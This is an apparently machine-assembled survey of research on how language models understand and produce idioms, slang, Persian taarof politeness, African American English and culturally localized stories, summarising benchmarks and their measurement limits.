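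In low-resource languages, models also have more trouble recalling what idioms mean. Gemini still recognized the figurative meaning of 92.5% of the idioms in these languages, but Gemma fell from 96.4% in high-resource languages to 67.3%, and the average of the nine models fell from 69.3% to 52.0%. In Yoruba, the most extreme case, Gemini scored 79.5% on idioms in context and GPT-5.2 scored 52.2%, while all seven open models scored between 23.1% and 25.4%, about what random guessing would give. This is a problem for communities that want a model they can run themselves, as some of the activists in Mexico did.

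Average accuracy rose from 54% with single sentences to 59% with dialogues, and from 47% to 54% in low-resource languages. The extra turns give clues about what the speaker intends. But part of the gain may come from how the answer options were written. GPT-5 drafted them to fit the dialogues, and annotators then revised them. The same options were used for the single sentences, where the literal option sometimes fitted less well, especially in Japanese.

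Native speakers who took a sample of the test in nine of the languages averaged 94%. The best proprietary model for each language averaged 81% on the same questions, and the best open model averaged 72%.

### Why the middle group of languages scored highest

Surprisingly, models did better on the middle-resource group (Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic) than on the high-resource group (Chinese, Japanese and Russian). On single sentences, GPT-5.2 scored 90% in the middle-resource group and 65% in the high-resource group.

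Almheiri and colleagues offer two explanations. The training text for the middle group may be smaller but cleaner, and its test questions contain fewer of the difficult literal uses. None of the Vietnamese idioms has a literal use in the dataset, and only 57% of the Indonesian ones do.

The mix of questions contributes to the gap but can't explain most of it. Literal uses make up about a third of the questions in the middle group and half of those in the high group. If they made up half in the middle group too, Gemini's score there would fall from about 90% to 86%, still far above its 69% in the high group.

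Most of the difference comes from how models handled the literal uses they did see. Gemini got 72.1% of them right in the middle group and 40.2% in the high group. The middle figure comes from only two languages, so it may reflect the particular idioms or answer options more than the amount of training text. Nobody has tested the idea about cleaner text. A team should look at the literal and figurative scores for its own language separately and give little weight to the group average.

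### Picking a meaning and writing one

Scores depend heavily on whether the model has to write the explanation. In *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026), models read a short Persian dialogue ending in a proverb and chose what the speaker meant. The wrong options were a literal reading, a plausible misreading and something irrelevant. All eight models scored above 90%, though the proverbs were well known, and most errors were plausible misreadings. When the models had to match a Persian proverb to one of two English proverbs, the best score was only 79%, so a model that understands a proverb may still translate it badly.

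Models did much worse on Bengali idioms. In *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*, Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to explain 100 idioms in their own words. Five specialists in Bengali linguistics marked each answer from 0 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, earned 47.6% of the marks, while 15 Bangladeshi students averaged 83.4%. Gemini's answers mostly got either full marks (38 idioms) or zero (46 idioms).

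Vietnamese allows a closer comparison because both MIDI and *VIVID* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cover it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.5% on MIDI's Vietnamese questions. In VIVID, models wrote explanations of 1,636 Vietnamese idioms and proverbs, and GPT-4.1 marked them from 0 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 2.46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.29. The tests differ in their choice of idioms as well as their format. MIDI's annotators chose commonly used idioms, while VIVID drew on dictionaries, and 46% of its entries contain uncommon or archaic words. The Gemini models were also different versions.

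The written answers show how the models went wrong, which a multiple-choice score can't. Some models saw metaphors that weren't there, such as reading a plain description of a buffalo's hide as a comment on human character. Models also missed irony, and often took a saying that mocks showy people who lack substance as advice to be humble. A storyteller who made that mistake would give the saying to the wrong character.

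With three worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose to 2.60, but GPT-4o's fell to 2.04. Do and colleagues found that GPT-4o copied the examples' moralizing tone and invented lessons. For instance, it correctly explained a phrase about recovering from an illness, then reinterpreted it as a metaphor for immaturity.

An Italian test shows that a model can remember a proverb without reading it carefully. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models the beginnings of 100 common proverbs to complete. DeepSeek V3 completed 92% of them correctly. When it had to choose between four false endings and "none of the other answers", which was always right, its score fell to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 88% to 6%. OpenAI's o3, the strongest reasoning model, scored 86%.

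When most models chose a wrong ending, it was usually a literal synonym of the right one. An English equivalent would be completing "actions speak" with "at higher volume compared to speech". The task required the exact proverb, so these answers were wrong. They keep the proverb's meaning but lose its wording, which is essential to someone who wants a story to sound right.

### New slang and newer models

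Korean researchers have used neologisms, or newly coined words and phrases, to test whether models keep up with how people talk now, which a book from 1949 can't show. Many neologisms aren't strictly idioms, because a reader can work them out from their parts, but they also test whether a model has encountered an expression or can infer its meaning from use.

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 expressions that had appeared in Korean news since 2020. The tasks included filling a blank, writing a definition and recovering the words inside a blend, such as *danmato*, from the words for "sweet" and "tomato". Average scores on most tasks were around 30 to 50 out of 100. Most of the models were newer than many of the words, so Lee and colleagues think the words' rarity may also contribute to the low scores. They left out expressions specific to one group, which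 are the kind a small community would want to test.

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 dated neologisms from sources including news, chat messages, video comments and spoken dialogue. They tested 21 models, including two released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. For each model, they separated the words that appeared before its training data ended from those that appeared later.

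| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, older / newer words | Claude Sonnet 5, older / newer words |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word, seeing it alone | 57.5% / 19.5% | 40.8% / 11.2% |
| Define the word after one example sentence | 70.0% / 41.5% | 62.2% / 41.8% |
| Choose the word for a blank from four options | 97.8% / 100.0% | 92.8% / 86.4% |

A single example sentence roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on newer words and nearly quadrupled Claude's, but both models still failed to define most of those words correctly. The figures for newer words are less certain because only 237 entries date from 2025 or 2026. Everyday slang was harder than institutional language, which often consists of phrases whose parts reveal the meaning. Slang often shortens those parts, as in *gapbunssa* (a sudden awkward silence), which keeps one syllable from each of three words.

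The last row of the table seems to contradict Attia and colleagues, who found choosing an expression harder than explaining it, but the two studies tested explanation differently. Attia and colleagues had models choose between explanations, while the models in the Korean study had to write a definition that matched the reference. Kim and colleagues also found that when models could not define a word, they still chose it correctly to fill a blank 85.9% of the time. A model can evidently find the right word by eliminating the others, so the difficulty of choosing depends largely on how plausible the wrong options are. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model could use the word.

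### What models write

Both Attia and colleagues and Almheiri and colleagues learned something about production by accident, when they used models to help write their tests.

To produce the 150 sentences for the Egyptian test of use, Attia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each idiom with its explanation and asked for an example in Egyptian Arabic. A native speaker then changed 77 of the sentences. The changes ranged from small adjustments of dialect to complete rewriting, and some only added examples about women, whom the model had left out, so not all 77 count as failures. The sentences also drew on a narrow range of situations, with office life appearing often. The word for "work" appeared 29 times and "manager" 7 times.

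Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 write MIDI's dialogues and answer options, again giving it each idiom's meaning. Its output in Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau (a language of Indonesia) and Yoruba was almost unusable, and the annotators rewrote nearly all of it. Yet GPT-5.2, a later version, scored 87.1% on the Emirati questions, higher than it scored in Chinese, Japanese or Russian. A good comprehension score in a dialect therefore doesn't show that a model can write in it.

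The comparison is limited because the two versions may differ and the annotators were repairing text, not grading it. They didn't record how often the idiom itself was the problem. The model may have understood the idiom but surrounded it with stiff or standard Arabic, in which case it would still be a poor choice for writing a family's text messages.

In all of this work, someone told the model which idiom to use or gave it a short list. Two proverb benchmarks come somewhat closer to real use. In *BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025), a model reads a short story and picks which of five Brazilian proverbs fits it; the researchers drew the other four at random. ProverbEval, which covers four Ethiopian languages and English, includes a task in which the model has to supply a proverb to match a description of a meaning or situation, although the researchers still request one explicitly.

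None of these benchmarks measures whether a model uses a community's idioms unprompted, at the right moment and about as often as members do. The nearest evidence comes from a study of stock phrases in model-written English and Czech texts. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words in the English collection, mainly in text from post-trained models and rarely in text from models that had only been pretrained. The study suggests that developers pass such phrases on when they train one model on another's output. If so, the expressions an assistant uses most may have little to do with how any community talks.

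The way testers set up a scene can also change the result. Kim and colleagues had four copies of a model converse as members of an imaginary community in a situation that had produced a real Korean neologism. With no further help, a shared new name emerged in only 8% to 24% of sessions. Personas and a realistic social setting raised this to between 38% and 84%. Adding one neutral sentence about how Korean forms words raised it to between 88% and 94%. Abbreviations made up 32% of the models' names, twice their share among the real neologisms. The simulation covered only 25 neologisms, but it shows that testers can easily mistake the effect of a hint for spontaneous behavior.

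A fair test of unprompted use would have to avoid such hints. Testers could collect situations in which members remember using a particular idiom, then ask the model to write the conversation without mentioning idioms or proverbs. Members would mark the expressions that sound wrong and the places where they would have expected an idiom. Testers would also need recordings of members' own talk to check whether the model overuses idioms. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, models writing AAE used more dialect features than the real speakers did, and a model could overuse proverbs in the same way.

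## Testing conversational style

A tester can mark every answer about an idiom against one written definition, but the right reply to an invitation depends on who is speaking, where they are and what they have just said. In Bangla, even the choice of "you" depends on context, because the pronoun has three levels. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) describes one of them, *tumi*, as suitable for peers or for politely addressing someone of lower standing. A young person who used it to an elder could sound rude, even if the rest of the sentence was good.

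*PragAlign* (2026), a study of help with replies in Chinese and Japanese, points out that cultural data can't show whether a particular deadline is flexible or whether the recipient has already heard the news. A test has to include such facts, or the tester can't fairly mark a reply wrong.

### Taarof and the taxi fare

The most detailed test of a single conversational norm concerns *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. A taxi driver in Iran may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would normally recognize the offer as taarof and insist on paying.

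Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, turned situations like this into a test called TaarofBench. They code each scenario in the same way:

- Environment: a taxi in Iran
- Roles: the user is the driver and the model is the passenger
- Context: the ride has just ended
- Utterance: "Be my guest this time."
- Expected behavior: insist on paying

The model receives everything except the expected behavior and writes the next turn. GPT-4 then receives the expected behavior in writing and judges whether the reply meets it. On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-4's judgments matched human judgments 94% of the time.

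In about 30% of the scenarios, taarof would be out of place. When a boss gets up for coffee and offers an employee some, the employee should decline at first. But when an employee brings a traditional drink from his own culture to a meeting, the CEO should accept it, because declining could seem disrespectful. A model that always declines drinks would therefore get the second scenario wrong.

The full test has 450 scenarios, made up of 150 originals and two GPT-4 variations on each, which five native speakers reviewed. Sadr and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each group below. Heritage speakers are people who have a family connection to the language but have had less exposure to it than native speakers.

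| Group | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models performed much like people who had never learned the norm. Their high scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always answered directly would do well there whatever the scene. The models did best with gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing a gift at first. They did worst with compliments and requests.

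Native speakers' replies didn't match the expected taarof response almost a fifth of the time. The researchers took the expected responses from academic and cultural references, which Iranians don't always follow exactly. A model that scored 100% would therefore perform taarof more consistently than the Iranians in the study did.

The test also stops after one reply, though taarof usually takes several. A guest who has refused twice may accept the third offer, and a model that kept refusing would break the norm too. Longer dialogues can reveal other mistakes. Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, give a Korean example in which the politeness level suddenly shifts mid-conversation. In some of their own English, Chinese and Korean dialogues, a speaker breaks a norm and then has to repair the damage.

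*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a test of one politeness ritual is too narrow to assess a model's grasp of a culture. That is true, and a TaarofBench score doesn't measure a model's grasp of Iranian culture as a whole. But a team needs a test this narrow if it wants a model to respond properly to an offer of tea.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

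Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score on those that called for taarof from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained 12.8 and 11.0. The models were the same, so they must have learned something about taarof in training that they did not apply in English.

The English prompts already named Iran as the setting. Removing the country's name made little difference to the scores of GPT-4o, Claude or DeepSeek, but it lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points. For the larger models, the language of the prompt was evidently a much stronger cue than the name of the country.

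There are at least two explanations. The models may be able to work out the right behavior in either language but default to American-style directness in English. Or they may have learned taarof mainly as a set of Persian phrases that tend to follow one another, with little connection to an English description of the same scene, which would be a shallower kind of knowledge. A higher score reflects better judgment only if a model prompted in Persian still accepts the employee's drink, rather than simply refusing more often.

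Examples helped in English as well. With 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic, Llama 3's score rose from 37.2% to 57.6% on a held-out part of the test, and fine-tuning raised it further. Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign of latent knowledge, although the model may also have learned part of the norm from the examples.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) separates the two abilities more clearly by testing units of measurement, which have a correct answer in each country. For example, a user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, then asks for the temperature shown in a picture. After one such clue, models could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling the models to infer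 the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the bigger models.

This suggests a simple remedy, but taarof is much harder to get right than temperature units, where a model that has identified a French user only has to use Celsius. Even after it has identified a scene as Iranian, the model still has to weigh rank, friendship and what each person has already offered.

In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) found a similar gap when they tested seven small models on Persian customs, including taarof. The models averaged 76.7% on factual questions and 55.4% on questions about what was happening in a social scene. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since the factual questions also covered history and geography.

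The paired questions are more revealing. In one version a person follows a custom, and in the other the person breaks it in a way that would seem normal elsewhere. Qwen2-7B accepted 84% of the correct behaviors but rejected only 19% of the violations. Some models approved of standing up when elders arrive and also of staying seated for comfort. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73% of violations, while Dorna2, a version of it adapted to Persian, rejected only 30%. Dorna2 accepted more of the correct behaviors than Llama did, so a test without violations would have suggested that the adaptation had worked.

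### General politeness and the wrong reasons

A general measure of politeness can miss whether a reply follows a community's norms. Sadr and colleagues ran Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text into four levels of politeness, on Llama 3's replies. It rated 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the same replies met the Persian norm. One reply that passed Polite Guard was "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." This is polite in English, but a coworker in Iran should have declined first.

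An automatic judge can also miss a point made indirectly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested whether models refused harmful requests. English refusals usually began with "I cannot", while Farsi (Persian) refusals tended to start with an explanation. The judge model overlooked the Farsi refusals unless the refusal came at the very beginning. Judging was easier for GPT-4 in TaarofBench because people had already written down what the reply should do.

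A model can follow a conversational norm but give an objectionable reason for doing so. The researchers made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in a person's gender, which should not have changed the correct behavior. GPT-4o met the norm in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. Claude showed a similar gap. In one scenario, a woman offers a coworker some of her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that men and women in Iran should not share food. A judge that checks only for an initial refusal would mark this reply correct, though an Iranian reader would probably object to it more than to a cheerful acceptance.

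### AAE in generated interviews and tweets

For AAE, researchers can compare a model's style with recordings of real speech. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) counted seven grammatical features in CORAAL interviews and in tweets, then had three models generate both kinds of text. Each model wrote 1,000 interviews. The table gives the rates of three of these features per 10,000 interview sentences.

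| Feature | Real speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Habitual *be* ("He be doing too much", for something he does regularly) | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Gemma and Llama used "ain't", perhaps the feature that outsiders know best, far more than the speakers did, and used every other feature in the table far less. GPT-4o mini almost never used "ain't", but left out forms of "to be", as in "Your mama a weight-lifter", nearly twice as often as the speakers. The pattern was different in tweets, where GPT-4o mini used habitual *be* at twice the human rate and Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did.

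The prompts may explain part of the shortfall in the interviews. Dunlap and McCoy asked for AAE by name in the tweet prompt, but in the interview prompt they gave only the speaker's race, gender and city and asked for natural conversation. The counts for rare features are also uncertain. They report at least 96% accuracy for the programs that detected the features, based on a hand-checked sample of roughly 500 sentences. At the human rate, habitual *be* would appear only once or twice in that sample, so a program that never found it would still be over 99% accurate. The differences for "ain't" are more reliable because a program can search for the word itself.

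The researchers also read ten interviews from each model. Many of the invented speakers grew up poor with an absent father, in a neighborhood full of gangs, and escaped through basketball or the army. The tone was still upbeat. GPT-4o mini's sentences averaged 0.26 for positive sentiment on a scale from -1 to 1, compared with 0.14 for the real interviews. Some invented speakers talked about mentoring and Black history, but the stories were very similar to one another.

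*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* compares how well models recognize AAE with how much they use it, on the same 100 excerpts from CORAAL. When allowed to reason before answering, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 98% of the cases in which an excerpt contained one of five AAE features, and 85% of its detections were correct. But as with taarof, recognizing a way of speaking didn't lead the model to use it. When it continued the conversations, it used less AAE than the real speakers or either of the other two model set-ups.

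The 100 excerpts, each five turns long, came from interviews in which an African American interviewer was close to the speaker, which should have put the speaker at ease. Even so, 37 excerpts contained none of the five features.

### How particular communities react

Style includes a community's usual tone as well as its grammar. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested whether models could reproduce how 207 Reddit communities reacted to COVID-19 news in 2020. They collected 9,947 popular comments on 2,166 articles, then had two Gemini models write one comment for each post. The models received the article alone, the article and the community's name, or both plus the community's description of itself and instructions to reason about its values. GPT-5 labeled the tone of every real and generated comment.

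| Information given | Sarcastic comments: Gemini 2.5 Pro / 3.1 Pro | Tone matched a real comment on that post: 2.5 Pro / 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 37% / 35% | 36% / 31% |
| Plus community name | 30% / 28% | 35% / 34% |
| Plus description and reasoning | 22% / 23% | 31% / 31% |

Of the real comments, 22% were sarcastic. When given the most information about the community, both models produced sarcasm at almost exactly that rate, but neither got better at matching the tone members had used on a given post, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse. The information did help the models reproduce the community's average attitude and range of tones, so a test of averages alone would have shown clear progress.

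The match rates have no proper human comparison. Each post had at most five real comments to match, and Wen and colleagues don't report how often a comment from another genuine member would have matched them. The figures do show that telling the models about the community brought little or no improvement on individual posts.

The effect on particular communities is harder to judge because each contributed only about 11 posts. Adding the name raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate for 95 communities and lowered it for 75. Adding the description and reasoning as well raised it for 88 and lowered it for 88, compared with the article alone. Chance alone could produce many of these gains and losses.

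### When matching becomes caricature

People often shift toward the style of the person they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured it in 16 models by having them take over one side of existing English dialogues from the sixth turn. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and conversations written for language learners. For features such as the length of a turn, the researchers scored similarity as

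1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the values for the reply and the turn before it. A 10-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 1, and a 5-word reply to a 15-word turn scores 0.5.

The models usually converged, often more than people did. In 62.5% of the combinations of model and dialogue collection, their replies matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the original human replies did. In 79.2%, they reused significantly more of that turn's words. Models that had only been pretrained generally converged most, probably because pretraining rewards continuing a text in the style it already has. Instruction-tuned models were closer to people on most measures, but repeated names too often.

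A model can score high without adapting. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten", and the person replies by offering to add "some" baby's breath. A pretrained Llama model asks whether the customer wants the flowers delivered. Llama's reply counts as the closer match on words like "some" and "many" because neither it nor the customer's message contains such a word. Blevins and colleagues found that pretrained models tend to use fewer of these words anyway.

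These results concern length, common words and names. Chatbots have the opposite problem with dialect, since Kou and colleagues found almost no convergence on AAE. Training can overcorrect this. When the researchers trained a small model on many examples that favored replies in AAE or Singlish (colloquial Singapore English), its Singlish replies contained 1.07 to 9.47 times the user's rate of dialect features, depending on the training run. Its AAE replies stayed below the user's rate. Some dialect also appeared in replies to people who had written in standard English.

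A reply that uses dialect features at nine times the user's rate is a caricature, even if every feature is grammatical. When dialect features appear in every sentence, the reader starts to notice the dialect more than the message. When a model has to infer the user's style, it may fill in whatever it most strongly associates with people like her. This could explain both Gemma's "ain't" and the basketball stories.

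Counting dialect features can reveal overuse, but not everything that makes a text read as an imitation. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, annotators therefore judged whether a text sounded exaggerated, forced or stereotyped. Their guidelines gave three examples: piling up features in a way no real speaker would, using them incorrectly, and sounding like mockery.

Even slight convergence can also be wrong, because many norms require two people to speak differently. The passenger should not accept the driver's offer in the same easy tone he uses to make it. A Bangladeshi grandmother may call her grandson *tumi*, but if he matched her and called her *tumi*, he would be addressing her as an equal.

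## Testing whether stories follow a community's narrative norms

A reader can spot a caricatured reply within a sentence or two. A generic story is harder to spot, because on its own it may seem to be about a particular person in a particular place. It becomes obviously generic only when the reader compares it with the stories the model writes for other communities.

Suppose someone asks a model for a story about theft for a Norwegian child. It might write this:

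> Freya lived in a village by a fjord. One morning she saw a man steal a waffle from the baker. She ran to the policeman, who caught the thief and locked him up. The whole village thanked Freya, and she learned that honesty matters.

Or it might write this:

> One morning Ole stole a waffle from the baker because he was hungry. The policeman gave him supper and the next day took him back to the bakery to learn the trade. That winter the bakery caught fire, and Ole was the first to arrive with a bucket.

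The first story is an example of templated localization, which puts local names, places and objects into a story that is otherwise the same for everyone. If Freya is replaced with Emma, the fjord with a lake and the waffle with a doughnut, it becomes an American story. The second is an example of holistic localization, in which a culture also shapes the plot, values and structure. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, and add that a template may be the right choice when the aim is only to make a text more familiar without changing its content.

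Ole's story borrows its plot from *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a children's book that almost everyone who grew up in Norway after 1955 knows. Three hungry thieves steal food, the policeman and townspeople reform them, and they save the town from a fire. Jill Walker Rettberg, a digital narrative scholar at the University of Bergen, discusses the book in *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. She thinks its plot supports the Norwegian justice system's preference for rehabilitation over punishment, and she worries that AI will crowd out such stories with American ones. One book doesn't establish a norm for a whole country, but a tester who looked only for fjords would overlook this plot and prefer Freya's story.

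### Masking the marker words

Bhatt and colleagues built an automatic test for story templates. If a model adapts stories to a nationality only by changing names and objects, then removing those words should leave stories that look alike. They had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. Most of the topics, such as corruption and recognition, came from surveys and theories about how values differ between cultures. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, for a total of 120,625 stories per model.

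The researchers first scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality, using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). The standard formula for a word *w* and a nationality *c* is

NPMI(*w*, *c*) = log[ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*)) ] / −log *p*(*w*, *c*).

Here *p*(*w*) is the word's share of all the words in the collection, *p*(*c*) is the share that comes from that nationality's stories, and *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share made up of that word in that nationality's stories. For example, a collection might have 10,000 words, 1,000 of them from Norwegian stories. If "fjord" appears 10 times, always in a Norwegian story, then *p*(*w*, *c*) and *p*(*w*) are both 0.001 and *p*(*c*) is 0.1, so the fraction in square brackets is 10. In base-10 logarithms the score is 1/3, or about 0.33. If "friend" also appears 10 times in the Norwegian stories, but 100 times overall,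 its fraction is 0.001 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so "friend" scores 0.

Next, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that identifies the nationality from a story. On GPT-4o mini's stories it scored 0.968 out of 1, where random guessing would score about 0.005. They then masked increasing numbers of the highest-scoring words (the marker words) until the classifier did no better than guessing. This required masking 9% of the vocabulary for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Masking random words lowered the classifier's score less.

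Finally, they compared what remained. The phrase "there lived a young boy named" followed by a mask turned up for all 193 nationalities, and "loved to play" followed by a mask turned up for 58, with baseball, cricket or hockey underneath. To measure such overlap, they listed every four-word sequence in two stories on the same topic and divided the number the stories shared by the number of different sequences in the two together. The results for GPT-4o mini were:

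| Pairs of stories | Original | After masking marker words | After masking random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different nationalities | 0.0161 | 0.0206 | 0.0080 |
| Same nationality | 0.0217 | 0.0247 | 0.0224 |

Masking the marker words raised the similarity between stories for different nationalities by 28% for this model, and by 26% to 67% across the five models. The longest run of words two stories shared grew by 12% to 23%. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert cultural markers into a narrative that is not specific to any culture.

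### Shared wording and shared plots

The similarities are small in absolute terms. If two stories each contained 500 different four-word sequences, a score of 0.0161 would mean they shared about 16 of them, and 0.0206 about 20. Freya's story and its American twin would share far more than that. So the models don't fill in a fixed form word for word, and "template" must mean something looser, such as a stock of phrases or a familiar plot.

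Overlapping words can't reveal a familiar plot, though. The two theft stories above share the words "a waffle from the baker" but treat the thief in opposite ways. Two other stories could have identical plots without sharing any four consecutive words.

Random masking halved the similarity between nationalities, so masking does not in itself make texts more alike, even though every mask looks the same. However, the comparison between masking random words and masking marker words is probably a little unfair. Random words include some that occur in every nationality's stories, and hiding such a word in only one of two stories breaks a phrase they shared. Marker words rarely occur in other nationalities' stories, so hiding them breaks few shared phrases. This would also explain why random masking barely changed the similarity between stories of the same nationality, which presumably lost the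 same words.

The classifier provides weaker evidence than it appears to. It was trained on complete stories, in which a name like Haruto gives away the nationality, so it could do well without learning subtler clues. The researchers didn't retrain it on masked stories. The collapse in its performance shows that masking removed the clues it relied on most, but a retrained classifier might have found others. The table suggests that some clues survived masking, since masked stories for the same nationality were still more alike than masked stories for different ones. Bhatt and colleagues accept that some signal of nationality remained.

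They also had no human-written stories for comparison. People from 193 countries writing English children's stories about honesty might well share some openings and morals too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to an influential claim that different language models give much the same answers to open-ended questions. The research behind that claim compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so some of the similarity came from answering the same question. It also collected no human answers for comparison.

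The masking experiment is good evidence that names and objects are the main cues to nationality in these stories, but weaker evidence about plot. It also covers only one genre in one language, and the stories came from models that were already old or small when the paper appeared.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the marker words against a collection of stereotypes that people from the countries concerned had helped to rate for offensiveness. In GPT-4o mini's stories, 61 countries had at least one marker word that matched a stereotype. The average rating was neutral or inoffensive for 42 countries and offensive for 19, mostly in Africa and West Asia. Examples include "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh. These averages are based on very few words, because fewer than 1% of the marker words matched a stereotype for all but three countries. The check also ignores context, so a story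 in which a Syrian girl stops a violent quarrel would count against the model. A team would have to read the words in context before deciding what to fix.

### Reading the plots

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) did look at plot, in stories written by the same model, GPT-4o mini. Rettberg and Wigers generated 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, using the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and changing the nationality each time. They counted words across the whole collection, then closely read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories and samples from many other countries.

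One plot recurred. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns to it from the city. The community has lost touch with its traditions, or a developer threatens it. She organizes a festival or something similar, and the community revives. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the main character teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some Indian characters leave their village for an education, but many of them come back.

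The Norwegian stories add a forest spirit who warns of an imbalance with nature. Twenty of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines", and their heroines are often named Freya, which is rare in Norway today. Rettberg and Wigers contrast these stories with the folktales about Askeladden, the "Ash Lad", who leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom. He never considers returning to his village or organizing a festival there.

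The plot is most jarring in stories about real conflicts. In one Palestinian story, soldiers drive villagers into a refugee camp. The heroine organizes meetings, the community paints murals, protests spread around the world, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home. That ending would not suit someone who tells stories to bear witness.

Unlike the word counts, this evidence shows a repeated sequence of events. However, Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. A prompt that mentions only a nationality gives the model nothing else to write about, so a story about heritage is a fairly natural response. A person asked to write "a potential Norwegian story" for strangers might also include a fjord. Small wording changes also had odd effects. Without the word "potential", the model often summarized existing novels in early tests and switched to the country's own language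 in later ones. The Askeladden tales are traditional folktales, so stories by living Norwegian writers would have made a fairer comparison.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) did include human writers, along with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to one another's ideas, and had ten models answer the same prompts. Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 sets of three stories, choosing which of two stories was closer in narrative to the third. They agreed with each other 86% of the time. An automatic method judged the remaining sets by comparing themes, actions and outcomes, and it matched the annotators 82% of the time.

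The human-written candidate beat the model-written one only 9% to 17% of the time when a model had written the first story, and only 31% of the time when another person had. Thennal and Hatzel think the leading models write something close to an average human story, which resembles each person's story more than people's stories resemble one another. Their choice of stories may exaggerate the contrast, because they used only forum stories with at least 100 upvotes, and the forum's readers may reward surprising ideas.

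This experiment did not involve nationality, but it makes it harder to attribute the similarity in Rettberg and Wigers's collection entirely to their prompt. The common plot need not be the American one. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of fiction by popular Chinese models, also found very similar plots and describes a common three-part story in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. This plot is closer to Askeladden than to the village festival. A team should find out which plot its own model falls back on before it tries to correct for an American one.

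### What Indian readers marked as wrong

A story may also fail community members in its details. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) studied this in India, starting with 24 people at an academic institution. Nine discussed stories generated by GPT-4 in focus groups, and 15 read them individually. The stories were about festivals, weddings, childhoods and daily life in the participants' own regions. The researchers labeled the passages that participants objected to, then sorted the 18 initial labels into seven categories.

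| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune fill with decorations for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a South Indian household |
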